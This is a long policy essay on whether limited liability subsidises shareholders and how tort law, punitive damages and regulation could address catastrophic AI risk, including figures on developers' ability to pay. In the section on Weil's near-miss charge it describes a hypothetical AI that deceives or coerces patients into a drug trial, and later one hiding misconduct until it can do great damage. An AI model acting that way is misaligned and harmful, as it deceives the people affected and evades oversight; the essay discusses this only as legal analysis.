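A subsidy transfers value from some people to others, whether or not the recipients are a select group. Free insurance is a subsidy in the form of protection against a loss. Calling limited liability a subsidy or free insurance usually assumes that shareholders would otherwise have borne the loss, since nobody can insure them against a loss they would never have had to bear.

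The argument about AI companies depends on the law providing a benefit, and an externalized cost doesn't prove that it does. Simkovic points out that liability is limited in practice even where no law limits it. If a man with no savings carelessly burns down his neighbor's $1 million house, the neighbor bears nearly all of the loss. The investor does have money, and a legal rule keeps the town from collecting it, but a legal rule also protects her dentist's money. A critic who calls her protection a benefit has to explain why she would otherwise owe something when the dentist would not.

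### What shareholders would owe without the cap

Whether limited tort liability is a privilege depends on which other laws we imagine removing along with it. Without any company statutes, people who ran a business together for profit would ordinarily be partners, and each would be liable for all of the firm's tort damages. Compared with that rule, or with the pro rata liability that American Express's shareholders once had, limited liability is a large benefit.

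Suppose instead that lawmakers kept the company as a separate legal person and deleted only the clause that protects shareholders. The company, not its shareholders, employs the truck driver, so the company owes damages for his negligence. According to *The Foundations of Shareholder Capitalism* (2025), courts consistently treated a corporation's capital as a fund separate from its investors even before statutes limited liability. A court might therefore protect shareholders even without the clause. Their protection would still come from the law, because the law made the company a separate person.

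History does not settle the question either. Hansmann and Kraakman see the tort rule as largely an oversight, and some critics claim that limited liability was never meant to cover torts. Daniel Kahan disputed that claim as a law student, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal History Blog's *Kahan on the Origins of Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (2009). He argues that judges deliberately gave contract claimants benefits that they denied to tort victims. If he is right, critics cannot dismiss the tort rule as an oversight. But shareholders who escaped tort claims because judges favored lenders over victims were still benefiting from the law.

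Many defenders of the corporation are libertarians, who think the state should do little more than protect people, property and contracts. Their baseline for judging limited liability is a moral one. In *Corporations and Limited Liability for Torts*, the lawyer Stephan Kinsella tells fellow libertarians not to assume that the common law's rules on liability are just, and asks what a shareholder would owe under a just rule.

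### The case that a passive shareholder owes nothing

Hessen was answering the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who argued that companies receive special privileges from the state and should accept special restrictions in exchange. Nader's argument resembles the one about AI companies.

Hessen replies that limited liability for loans is an implied contract, because a lender who dislikes it can demand a personal guarantee. He concedes that this reasoning does not apply to torts, since an injured pedestrian has made no agreement with the company. The economist Peter Klein (2006), in *Is the Corporation a Creature of the State?*, also defends the corporation and makes the same distinction between loans and torts.

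Hessen examines why employers are liable for their employees' negligence. The doctrine, *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), arose when masters personally hired, instructed and supervised their servants. Courts later applied it to business owners and partners, on the theory that they also chose and supervised their staff. That reasoning doesn't cover a shareholder who does neither. Hessen concludes that whoever controls a business, which in a company would mean the officers, should be personally liable for its torts, whatever its legal form.

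This rule would be much tougher on many businesses than current law. Hessen condemns owners who put a business into a one-person company and deliberately give it too little capital and insurance. He considers the issue irrelevant to giant corporations, which he says have enough insurance or assets to pay. The billions of dollars in Superfund claims against Lyondell, Asarco and Chemtura make that hard to accept.

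According to the summary *Corporations*, the legal scholar Roger Pilon went further in 1979, arguing that victims have claims against the individuals who injured them and that making inactive shareholders pay violates their rights. *Rothbard on Corporations and Limited Liability for Tort* (Kinsella, 2010) quotes the economist Murray Rothbard, who similarly saw no reason except "deep pockets" to charge innocent stockholders for a manager's wrongdoing.

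On this view, shareholders should not even lose their investment unless they have agreed to that risk. Whether current law favors shareholders therefore depends on what it is compared with. When the plant company with $2 billion in assets causes a $10 billion accident, the cap saves shareholders $8 billion compared with partnership law, if they could have paid it, but current law costs them $2 billion compared with Pilon's rule. Hansmann and Kraakman thought few people would accept that a company's own assets should be out of victims' reach, but Pilon and Rothbard accept it as a starting point.

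Pilon gives victims more than a claim against a poor employee. He argues that people who must compensate those they injure must also be able to pay, from their own wealth or through insurance, before they put anyone at risk. He expects many workers to take dangerous jobs only if the company agrees by contract to cover them, so the company would usually end up paying. Pilon admits that no government could enforce such a duty for every activity and suggests applying it to specific dangers, such as cars and dynamite. If a government applied it to chemical plants, the plant company could not operate without another $8 billion of cover.

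Kinsella asks what distinguishes shareholders from everyone else who helps a company. Someone who buys Exxon shares on the stock market pays the previous owner, not Exxon. Customers give Exxon far more money, and lenders or unions may have more influence over it. If helping a company were enough to make people liable, customers, lenders and unions would owe damages too. Kinsella would hold people liable only for harm they cause. He doubts, for example, that owning a car should make you liable when a friend borrows it and runs someone over. He therefore thinks anyone who calls limited liability a privilege must first prove that shareholders should be liable.

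Pacific Legal Foundation's *More on corporate personhood* offers a cruder version. In its example, someone tells you to pay for a fatal crash caused by a distant cousin, then offers to let you off for $10,000. But you don't choose your cousins, share in their profits or vote on who drives, so the comparison leaves out the reasons for holding a shareholder liable.

Schley reaches a similar result without libertarian premises. He argues that tort law would judge shareholders by a negligence standard, and that this would protect them about as well as company law does, because directors and officers decide whether the company will be able to pay.

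### Partners, profits and control

Partnership law is an awkward precedent for this view. A partner owes damages for a crash caused by the firm's driver even if another partner hired him and she never met him. Richard Epstein, a legal scholar who generally favors free markets, acknowledges that limited liability "deviates from the ordinary common law principles of partnership and agency" (quoted in Mutualist Blog's *Manuscript Excerpt on the Corporate Form*, 2007). Pilon answers that the law is wrong about partners too. That is consistent, but it means he is proposing a new rule, so premise 2 can still be true of current law.

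Another reply is that shareholders have a different financial interest from lenders and customers. A lender receives the agreed interest and a customer pays the agreed price. Shareholders receive whatever is left, so when the plant company skips $50 million of safety work, the savings go to them. Pilon objects that customers, creditors and taxpayers also benefit from companies, and that an employer does not escape liability by losing money on the work. But the reply does not depend on whether the company made a profit that year, because shareholders agree to take what remains after the company has paid its costs, including damages. This is a good reason for them to lose their investment before a lender loses anything, but a weaker reason to take their houses, because a claim to the profits does not mean they did anything wrong.

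Control is a better reason. An owner with most of the votes can replace the board, and the board can replace the managers, even if, as Kinsella notes, a FedEx shareholder cannot borrow a company truck or meet in its conference room. Hessen accepts that active owners should be liable, so his defense does not cover them.

Ewing (2015), in *The Structure of Tort Law, Revisited*, challenges Pilon's premise that only individuals commit torts. Drawing on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, he argues that an organized group can itself be responsible for the harm it causes. If so, a company should pay from its own assets, contrary to Pilon. But Ewing's argument gives no reason to make the shareholders pay as well, since they can say that the wrongdoer was the company.

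### Free-market critics of the corporation

Some critics share the libertarians' commitment to property and contract but think it counts against the corporation. The economist Piet-Hein van Eeghen (2005), in *The Corporation at Issue, Part II*, disputes Hessen's claim that investors could create a company by contract alone. According to the extracts in Mutualist Blog's *Corporate Personhood*, he argues that a contract can make people joint owners but cannot create a separate legal person that owns the assets. Hessen describes registration as a formality, like recording a business name, but van Eeghen answers that the state appears to do little only because legislators have already passed the law that gives registration its effect.

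He also objects that shareholders take the profits of ownership without bearing all the losses, while managers control property they have not paid for. He does not object to limited partnerships, in which passive partners risk only their investment, because at least one general partner still bears full liability. In a company, every shareholder has a passive partner's protection and nobody bears the liability of a general partner.

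Kevin Carson, who runs Mutualist Blog, thinks nobody can know whether contracts could create a company. He objects that the state offers a ready-made company to anyone who files standard papers. This removes most of the cost of setting one up and makes companies more common than they would otherwise be.

Carson and Kinsella debated these points by email in *Pilon on Corporations*. Carson mainly objected that responsibility in a company is divided so that no one is fully accountable. Managers can claim to be serving the owners, and the owners can reply that they don't manage anything. Kinsella answered that one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. If a mafia boss orders a killing, the boss and the killer are both fully responsible. He agreed that managers who cause harm should be liable, and Carson conceded that this might matter more than shareholder liability.

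Kinsella is right that several people can be fully responsible for one harm, but they may still be unable to pay for it. If five managers were each fully responsible for the plant accident and each had $20 million, the victims would collect $100 million of the missing $8 billion.

### A pensioner, a parent company and a founder

Suppose a pensioner has $100,000 in an index fund, which buys shares in nearly every listed company, and $10 of that is in the plant company. Under the pro rata rule, she would owe $40 after the accident. She did not pick the company, and the fund's managers cast the votes. Hessen, Pilon and Kinsella would say she owes nothing, and only the arguments from partnership law and profit imply that she owes something. With a 2 percent yearly chance of an accident, the cap on liability is worth 80 cents a year to her. "Privilege" is an odd word for her position, even if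 the company's owners as a group receive a large subsidy.

A parent company that owns all of the plant company is in a different position because it chooses the board, decides how much capital the plant will have, and may have created the subsidiary to protect its other $18 billion from accident claims. Under Hessen's principle, which implies that controllers are liable, the parent would owe the missing $8 billion. It could more easily avoid liability under Kinsella's test, which depends on whether the parent's own people caused the leak. The Supreme Court applied a similar test in *Bestfoods*, and Akey and Appel found that subsidiaries did less to prevent pollution afterward. A parent can stay out of the plant's operations and still decide to leave it without enough money to pay for a disaster. Pilon's rule protects passive investors, but his duty to be able to pay would count against that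 decision.

Now suppose a founder has most of the votes but only 20 percent of the shares. She would owe $1.6 billion under the pro rata rule. If she personally ordered managers to skip inspections, the cap might not protect her even under current law, because it does not cover a shareholder's own wrongdoing. The cap matters more if she appointed a chief executive with a record of cutting corners and asked no questions. Current law would usually protect her personal fortune in that case, while Hessen would make her liable if she took an active part in choosing or supervising the people in charge.

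Premise 2 is therefore much easier to defend for parent companies and controlling founders than for pensioners. A critic can use Hessen's own principle against parent companies and founders, but needs a more contested view of ownership to show that pensioners would owe anything without limited liability.

### Subsidy and mispriced insurance

Millon finds the usual efficiency arguments for limited liability unpersuasive and concludes that it makes most sense as a subsidy to encourage business investment. He does not want to abolish the subsidy, and notes that legislators have extended it to several newer kinds of business, such as the limited liability company. He proposes piercing the corporate veil when owners fail to insure, which would restrict the subsidy to businesses whose controlling shareholders have been financially responsible.

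Millon and Pilon start from opposite views of what shareholders owe, but both object to a business that endangers strangers without arranging to compensate them for harm. They differ over large accidents. Millon would protect owners whose insurance was reasonable but turned out to be too small, while Pilon's principle, taken literally, requires enough to cover the harm.

Simkovic compares the liability cap to insurance that owners receive almost free. An ordinary insurer covers specific, measurable risks up to a limit and charges more for greater ones. The cap protects owners from losses of any size, including losses from dangers nobody yet understands. Simkovic thinks no private insurer would sell that cover at any price.

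He would make companies pay for the cap through a charge similar to a corporate income tax but more closely tied to risk. Any company could avoid the charge by giving up limited liability. Regulators would begin with similar charges for similar companies and watch which companies paid. Owners who knew their business was safe would tend to give up the cap, so if most companies in an industry kept it, regulators would raise the charge there and look for hidden dangers. For the plant company without the extra care, a charge that matched the risk would equal the $160 million yearly subsidy. That is more than the plant earns, so its owners would close it.

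Simkovic takes the fact that almost every business chooses limited liability as clear evidence that it is underpriced. But limited liability also covers debts such as loans and rent. A bakery's owner may incorporate to avoid personal liability for the rent, even if the bakery is unlikely to injure anyone. That choice shows that limited liability is worth more to the owner than the filing fee, but not how much of that value comes from protection against accident victims' claims.

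Kinsella denies that the cap is free insurance because he thinks a passive shareholder has no liability to insure. An economist could answer that any activity is subsidized when the people who profit from it do not pay its full costs. That definition avoids the dispute about what shareholders owe, but it also covers the man with no savings who burned down his neighbor's house. An economist could therefore use it to show that a dangerous business costs its owners too little to run, but not that the law has given them a privilege.

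### A benefit open to anyone who files a form

Early corporations often had exclusive rights to do work that governments had traditionally done, and Simkovic cites research that traces limited liability to the legal protection those governments had. A business that could not get a charter had good reason to call such treatment a special privilege. Today almost anyone can form a company by filing a document and paying a fee, so the corporate form's advantages are no longer reserved for a few, though judges may still call them special.

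Open access makes the rule fairer among business owners but does much less for people who are injured. The pedestrian could form a company too, but that would not help her collect from the company whose truck hit her. If everyone ran equally dangerous businesses, each person's protection might roughly make up for the risk from everyone else's. But children, retired people and most employees run no business, so they bear the risk without the protection.

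The cap also fails Hessen's test of whether owners could get the same result by contract. Ten investors can agree that none of them will pay for accidents, but their agreement does not bind a pedestrian they injure. It could not bind a government either, but *A Federalism-Based Rationale for Limited Liability* points out that the cap allows a state to stop other states from imposing liability on the owners of companies it has chartered.

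A defender might answer that the law limits ordinary people's liability too. Simkovic notes that American bankruptcy law protects some of a person's property and much of her future income from creditors. But someone who goes bankrupt usually has to give up most of what she owns beyond basic necessities, whereas a shareholder with $500 million in other assets can keep all of it when the company goes bankrupt.

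## Harms too large for anyone to compensate

Changing what shareholders owe helps victims only if the shareholders can pay. After the plant company's $10 billion accident, its widely scattered shareholders could have covered the unpaid $8 billion, but the victims went without it because of the cap on shareholders' liability. After a large enough disaster, most victims would go unpaid under any liability rule.

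### Unpaid, uninsurable and uncompensable harm

Victims often go uncompensated because the company that harmed them has too little money, even though its owners or parent company could pay. Making the owners or parent company liable, as Hansmann and Kraakman or Mendelson proposed, would help in such cases.

Some harms are too large for any insurer to cover. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, says liability policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. Rich shareholders might be able to pay for harm beyond that.

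A harm is uncompensable if no payment could make up for it, because the victims are dead, no fund is large enough or no court is left to order payment. Even a single death is uncompensable, since the damages go to the victim's relatives, but liability can still deter a company from causing it because the company has to pay someone. The deterrent fails when nobody can collect, as in Weil's examples of human extinction, a disaster that stops the courts from working, and an accident that kills a million people and bankrupts the company responsible.

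### Where unlimited liability stops helping

Suppose an AI developer has $1 trillion in assets, and its shareholders have another $20 trillion that courts could reach. Ten million deaths, valued at $10 million each, come to $100 trillion.

| Deaths | Damages | Collected with the cap | Most that victims' families could collect without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
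| 1 million | $10 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
| 10 million | $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $21 trillion |
| 100 million | $1,000 trillion | $1 trillion | $21 trillion |

The $10 million figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks, not a price at which anyone would sell their life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Weil notes that courts tend to award somewhat less, largely because they leave out what the victim's life was worth to the victim.

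Removing the cap could cover the damages for a million deaths in full, but for ten million deaths it would raise the payment only from 1 percent of the damages to 21 percent. American households had a combined net worth of roughly $175 trillion in mid-2025, by the Federal Reserve's estimate. Paying damages of $100 trillion would take more than half of that, including the homes and pensions of people who had never owned a share in the developer. Selling so much property at once would also lower its price.

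These damages are a hundred times what the developer is worth, while Hansmann and Kraakman treated five times as a likely maximum. Under their pro rata rule, a shareholder who had put more than 1 percent of her wealth into the company could not pay her part of the damages.

The same limit weakens the incentive to take care. A precaution that makes the ten-million-death disaster less likely by one in 10,000 is worth $10 billion to society. It is worth $100 million to the developer's owners with limited liability and at most $2.1 billion without it, so even without it they would refuse to spend $3 billion on the precaution. Abolishing limited liability narrows the gap between what owners risk and what other people risk, but doesn't close it, because the company and all its shareholders together couldn't pay for a disaster this large.

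Critics therefore cannot blame the cap for the whole shortfall. The cap accounts for at most $20 trillion of the $99 trillion that the victims' families would not receive under current law. The other $79 trillion would go unpaid even if the developer were an ordinary partnership.

Extinction would kill the owners too, which gives them a reason for caution apart from the law, but Weil doubts that it is enough. He imagines a developer with a 50 percent chance of earning $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of it is an expected loss of $80 billion. The gamble may look good to the developer, but its expected earnings are only $50 billion, so it is bad for the world unless customers gain a great deal from it, even before counting future generations.

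### Nozick on risk and compensation

The philosopher Robert Nozick believed in strong individual rights and a minimal state, but he did not think that paying for harm always makes a risky act permissible. Some other defenders of free markets would let people take risks as long as they pay for any harm.

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, treats a person's rights as a boundary and considers a rule that would let anyone cross it without permission if they paid the victim enough to leave her no worse off. He rejects this as a general rule, partly because of the fear it would cause. Someone might think afterwards that $2,000 made up for a broken arm, but she would spend a nervous month if a stranger announced that he might break her arm and pay her $2,000. People who were afraid but never attacked would get nothing. Nozick adds that some injuries cannot be compensated, and that a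 person who plans to pay compensation may not be able to afford it. If the rule allows an act only when the victim is compensated, it in effect forbids any act for which nobody could pay the compensation.

Forbidding every unconsented crossing would be too strict, because people cause accidents and often cannot find out in advance whom they might hurt. For acts that only risk harm, Nozick lists three possible rules:

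- forbid the act, even if it turns out to hurt nobody;
- allow it if the person who takes the risk compensates those he actually harms;
- allow it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk, whether or not he harms them.

Death is the hardest case for Nozick. If money can't compensate the dead, he suggests, the next best thing might be to pay everyone who bears the risk. If a death is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk of death would require a payment of $10 a person. A developer that imposed this risk on the whole world would owe $80 billion before it started. Nozick warns that calculating and delivering these payments would be enormously cumbersome. He also describes a market in which living people could sell the right to any compensation for their deaths. That wouldn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay the compensation or collect it.

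Nozick also asks whether the state may stop someone from taking a risk that he has neither the money nor the insurance to cover. He thinks a free society should not forbid every uninsured risk, yet he asks, "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?" His answer, the Principle of Compensation, concerns what the public owes the person it stops. If it bars an epileptic from driving, it must make up for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis, because almost everyone else may drive. But a factory's neighbors owe the manufacturer nothing for stopping him from using a very risky, efficient process, as long as he has other profitable ways to work.

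In *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, Handfield points out that Nozick admits he has no theory of what counts as a disadvantage. Handfield thinks the argument needs an objective standard, under which it would not matter how much someone loved the forbidden activity. Under that standard, a developer with other profitable products could not demand compensation just because a regulator had stopped its favorite project.

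Nozick's reasoning rules out a promise to pay victims afterward if no payment could compensate them. If paying everyone in advance is impractical, the state must either forbid the act or allow it without full compensation. Forbidding every risk of uncompensable harm would ban ordinary activities such as driving, which carries a small risk of killing someone. Nozick's account gives a libertarian reason to restrict serious catastrophic risks, but he does not say how likely a disaster must be before the state may forbid the act, and he doubts that any theory of natural rights has found a principled threshold. Not all libertarians accept his larger theory. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's justification of the state fails at every step.

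### Weil's charge for near misses

Weil proposes to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, because there may be no courts to collect damages afterward. If an AI system caused a smaller harm in a way that showed it could have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay the victims punitive damages on top of compensation.

In Weil's post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and some of them fall ill. A system willing to do this might have done something much worse. Each victim's punitive damages, S, would be:

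S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it when training or releasing the system.
- CP is this victim's ordinary damages. CT is the total compensable harm to expect from the system.
- EP measures how closely the risk of disaster is tied to this victim's kind of injury. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent.
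- EA is the average of that measure over all the compensable harm.

Suppose the release carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million people, so N is $100 million. Suppose also that the trial had a one-in-ten chance of going wrong and injuring 200 patients, with damages of $1 million each. CT is therefore a tenth of $200 million, or $20 million. The trial does go wrong, and deception accounts for 150 of the injuries, each with an EP of 1. Ordinary dosing errors account for the other 50, each with an EP of 0.2. The average, EA, is 0.8.

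A deceived patient receives $100 million × (1/20) × (1/0.8), or $6.25 million, in addition to her $1 million in ordinary damages. A patient hurt by a dosing error receives an extra $1.25 million. The punitive damages for all 200 patients add up to $1 billion. Because the developer had a one-in-ten chance of paying that sum, its expected payment was $100 million, equal to the expected harm from the disaster.

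This works only if CT is the harm expected before the release. Weil suggests at one point that courts could estimate CT from the harm the system actually did, which is $200 million here. The total award would then be $100 million, and the developer's expected payment would be only $10 million.

American law would have to change before courts could apply the formula. In another post, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil explains that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and that there is no precedent for basing them on a disaster that did not happen. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes.

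### Objections to the charge

A catastrophe may come without a near miss. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that his proposal would not work for such risks. He points out that the proposal can work even if no near miss happens, as long as developers expect that one probably would. But if a system could hide its misconduct until it was able to do enormous damage, developers would have little reason to expect a near miss.

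Experts also disagree widely about the probabilities. If the chance of killing ten million people were one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the total award in the drug trial would be $100 billion instead of $1 billion. Weil replies that large jury errors would not undermine the incentive unless they consistently leaned in one direction. He adds that writing safety rules takes even more knowledge, because regulators must know how to reduce a risk as well as how large it is. That is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against a duty to test systems and report the results. A developer that dismisses the danger may expect juries to do the same. Weil would therefore require developers to buy insurance, so that a more cautious insurer also had to assess the risk.

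Developers might learn to prevent only the small incidents that lead to lawsuits. The formula offers some protection against this. If the developer cut the chance of a failed trial from one in ten to one in twenty without making a disaster less likely, CT would halve, the total award would double to $2 billion, and the expected payment would stay at $100 million. But if the developer eliminated every compensable incident, it would pay nothing, however dangerous the system remained. Weil acknowledges this problem and hopes giving heavy weight to EP will reduce it.

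The award may also be more than the developer can pay. If the chance of killing ten million people was one in 1,000, N would be $100 billion and the award after a failed trial would be $1 trillion, which is all of the developer's assets. At one in 100, the award would be $10 trillion. On AXRP, Weil concedes that damages would be too large to collect if the risk of disaster was very high. He estimates that letting victims collect from everyone responsible would raise the maximum payment less than tenfold, so it would help only somewhat.

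Limited liability would cap what the developer's owners pay at $1 trillion of a $10 trillion award. Without the cap, shareholders with another $20 trillion might be able to cover the rest. They still could not compensate for ten million deaths, but unlimited liability could make Weil's charge for risking those deaths more effective.

### When to regulate before harm occurs

Rules that apply before any harm, which lawyers call ex ante regulation, do not depend on anyone's ability to pay afterward. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which became a journal article in 1984, names four considerations for choosing between such rules and liability:

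- whether the regulator or the people running the activity know more about the risk;
- whether those people could pay for all the harm;
- whether they might escape a lawsuit;
- how much each system costs to run.

Shavell concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for substantial regulation. His considerations conflict for catastrophic AI risks. Developers usually know more about their systems than officials do, which favors liability. But developers could not pay for the largest disasters, and nobody could sue them after the worst ones, which favors regulation. Liability is often cheaper to administer because courts act only after an injury, but that saving matters little if the first injury is a catastrophe.

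Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and liability deters firms less when they cannot pay for the harm or may not be sued.

### Ramakrishnan on negligence and insolvency

Ramakrishnan (2026), a law professor at Yale, also wants both. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the main form of liability for developers of general-purpose AI models. Negligence can cover many kinds of carelessness, including poor security that lets someone steal a model and dangerous use inside the company. It also lets courts consider benefits to outsiders. For example, a model that helps some criminals attack computer networks may help many more people defend them, and strict liability could discourage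 its release.

Weil argues that negligence law barely addresses whether a developer should have built a system at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees. He cites a Pennsylvania decision that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and thinks courts could treat the release of an unreasonably dangerous model the same way.

Ramakrishnan also agrees with Shavell that when a disaster would bankrupt a firm, negligence gives it more reason to be careful than strict liability does. He illustrates the extent of this advantage with a developer that has $5 billion in assets, might cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and can choose among three safety programs. The table adds the cost of each program to the expected harm or damages, assuming that courts accept the advanced program as reasonable care.

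| Program and its cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million |

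The developer would choose the basic program under strict liability and the advanced one under negligence. Ramakrishnan says negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the comprehensive program, but his numbers don't support that for a developer concerned only with average costs. Even with no precautions, it would expect to lose only $100 million, so it would not spend $200 million to avoid liability. If courts required the comprehensive program, the developer would choose the basic one instead.

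### Why liability can discourage a search for danger

A developer that tests its model for dangerous behavior may create evidence for a future lawsuit against itself. The results could help a victim prove that the model caused her injury, or show that managers knew of the risk, which could lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan accepts that careful testing can also help a company prove it took reasonable care. He still fears that liability will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks that few outsiders can study.

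He thinks strict liability would not solve this problem, because victims would still have to prove what caused their injuries. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can record how people use it. If it lets anyone download the model, the victims of a cyberattack may never be able to show which model the attacker used. The more dangerous method of release can therefore make a lawsuit less likely to succeed. Under negligence, a developer that chose this method without a good reason would at least risk being found careless.

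Liability can also encourage recklessness after a disaster. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion expects to owe $2 trillion. It might earn enough to survive by rushing out a more powerful system. If that system causes another disaster, the owners lose nothing more, because they were already going to lose the company. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection". Negligence liability may reduce the temptation, since the developer could still hope to win the first case and would not want to look reckless to the jury, but he doubts any form of liability would remove it.

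Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators consider extra damages for developers that fail to disclose harm or to hire independent investigators, and personal liability for directors and officers in some catastrophes. He doubts these changes would be enough, and thinks the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do so before anyone is hurt. Such rules could range from disclosure to the close supervision that governments apply to nuclear power. In 2024 he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature, but he now thinks dangerous capabilities are emerging.

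In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the suggestion by Ramakrishnan and two co-authors that tort law should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil doubts that Congress can write rules that reliably make AI safe, though he accepts specific safety requirements if they leave victims free to sue. For catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning, he agrees that governments will need tools other than liability.

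## Whether AI developers could pay for a catastrophe

After many disasters, courts would still function and surviving victims could sue. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses both as reference points for the harm that might result if someone used AI to attack power grids or design a virus. Whether a developer could pay for harm on that scale depends on its assets and other debts.

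### Three developers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. Its market value at the end of that day was roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By December 4 the shares were about 45 percent above the offering price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), which implies a market value of about $2.2 trillion.

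The company has far less money than that. It had $131 billion on hand before the sale, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of its filing. Investors then paid about $81 billion for shares in November, but Anthropic received nothing for any that existing stockholders sold. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of about $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026). It had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing.

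Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose net assets and yearly revenue were each in the hundreds of billions of dollars when Trout examined them in 2025. Google itself sells access to DeepMind's Gemini models, so a claim over Gemini would probably be against a company that also owns a very profitable advertising business. If Alphabet moved its AI work into a subsidiary with little capital, limited liability would normally protect the rest of the group.

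Mistral, a French company, publishes the weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) of many of its models. In mid-2025 it earned about $30 million a year, by Trout's figures, and investors valued it at about $6 billion. It raised another €1.7 billion that September, about a tenth of a $20 billion judgment. Mistral can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* points out that if another business builds a product on such a model and the product injures someone, it is unclear which company should pay.

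The table ignores insurance and other creditors.

| Developer | $20 billion of harm | $125 billion of harm | $16 trillion of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could pay from money on hand | Could just pay, using nearly all its money | Could pay about 1 percent |
| Google DeepMind, if Alphabet's assets are within reach | Could pay | Could probably pay | Could pay a few percent |
| Mistral | Could pay perhaps a tenth | Could pay almost nothing | Could pay almost nothing |

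### Why market value is not a fund for victims

Anthropic's market value in early December was about 17 times the money it had reported. Most of the difference came from investors' hope for future profits. Victims can't collect compensation from that hope, and a disaster the company caused would destroy much of it.

A company can turn its market value into money for victims by selling new shares, but only if its business is still worth more than it owes after the disaster. Suppose it owes victims $100 billion and its business is still worth $1 trillion. New investors would put in the $100 billion because the company would be sound once it had paid. Now suppose it owes $500 billion and the disaster has cut the value of the business, including its cash, to $300 billion. The first $200 billion from new investors would go to the victims and leave the shares worth nothing, so nobody would invest.

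Victims could take over a ruined company and keep its future profits, as the trust for victims of the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville partly did. They might get less from taking over an AI developer. Trout notes that much of a young developer's value lies in its software, know-how and staff, and California law lets the staff leave to work for competitors.

Victims would also have to share whatever was left. If a company has assets A that no lender has secured, and owes victims V and other unsecured creditors C, the victims normally receive:

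A × V / (V + C)

If Anthropic had $131 billion and owed $500 billion to victims and $200 billion to other creditors, the victims would receive about $94 billion, or 19 cents on the dollar. Without the other creditors, they would receive 26 cents.

C is hard to estimate because a promise to spend money over many years is not yet a debt. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter by capefearadvisors, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing under a contract that runs until May 2029. The remaining payments from December 2026 total $37.5 billion, but either side can cancel on ninety days' notice, which would reduce the bill to less than $4 billion. Other commitments, such as a twenty-year lease on a site in Kentucky, are harder to escape.

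Victims also could not sell some of the equipment Anthropic uses, because Anthropic doesn't own it. A separate financing company bought Google chips with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic.

### What insurers would cover

Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of liability cover. Single policies for airlines and nuclear operators reach only the low billions, though some companies combine several. American insurers in this part of the market held about $1.1 trillion in 2023 to absorb unexpected losses of every kind, so they could not risk much of it on one developer.

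Trout then asks which developers a $20 billion judgment would bankrupt. In 2025 he thought it extremely unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but likely to bankrupt many of the startups. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, because each might be able to raise the money if its investors stayed calm. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion and had about $2 billion in yearly revenue. It could now pay $20 billion with 15 percent of the money it has on hand, so it passes his test. But he chose $20 billion because insurers might cover that much, and a catastrophe could cost more.

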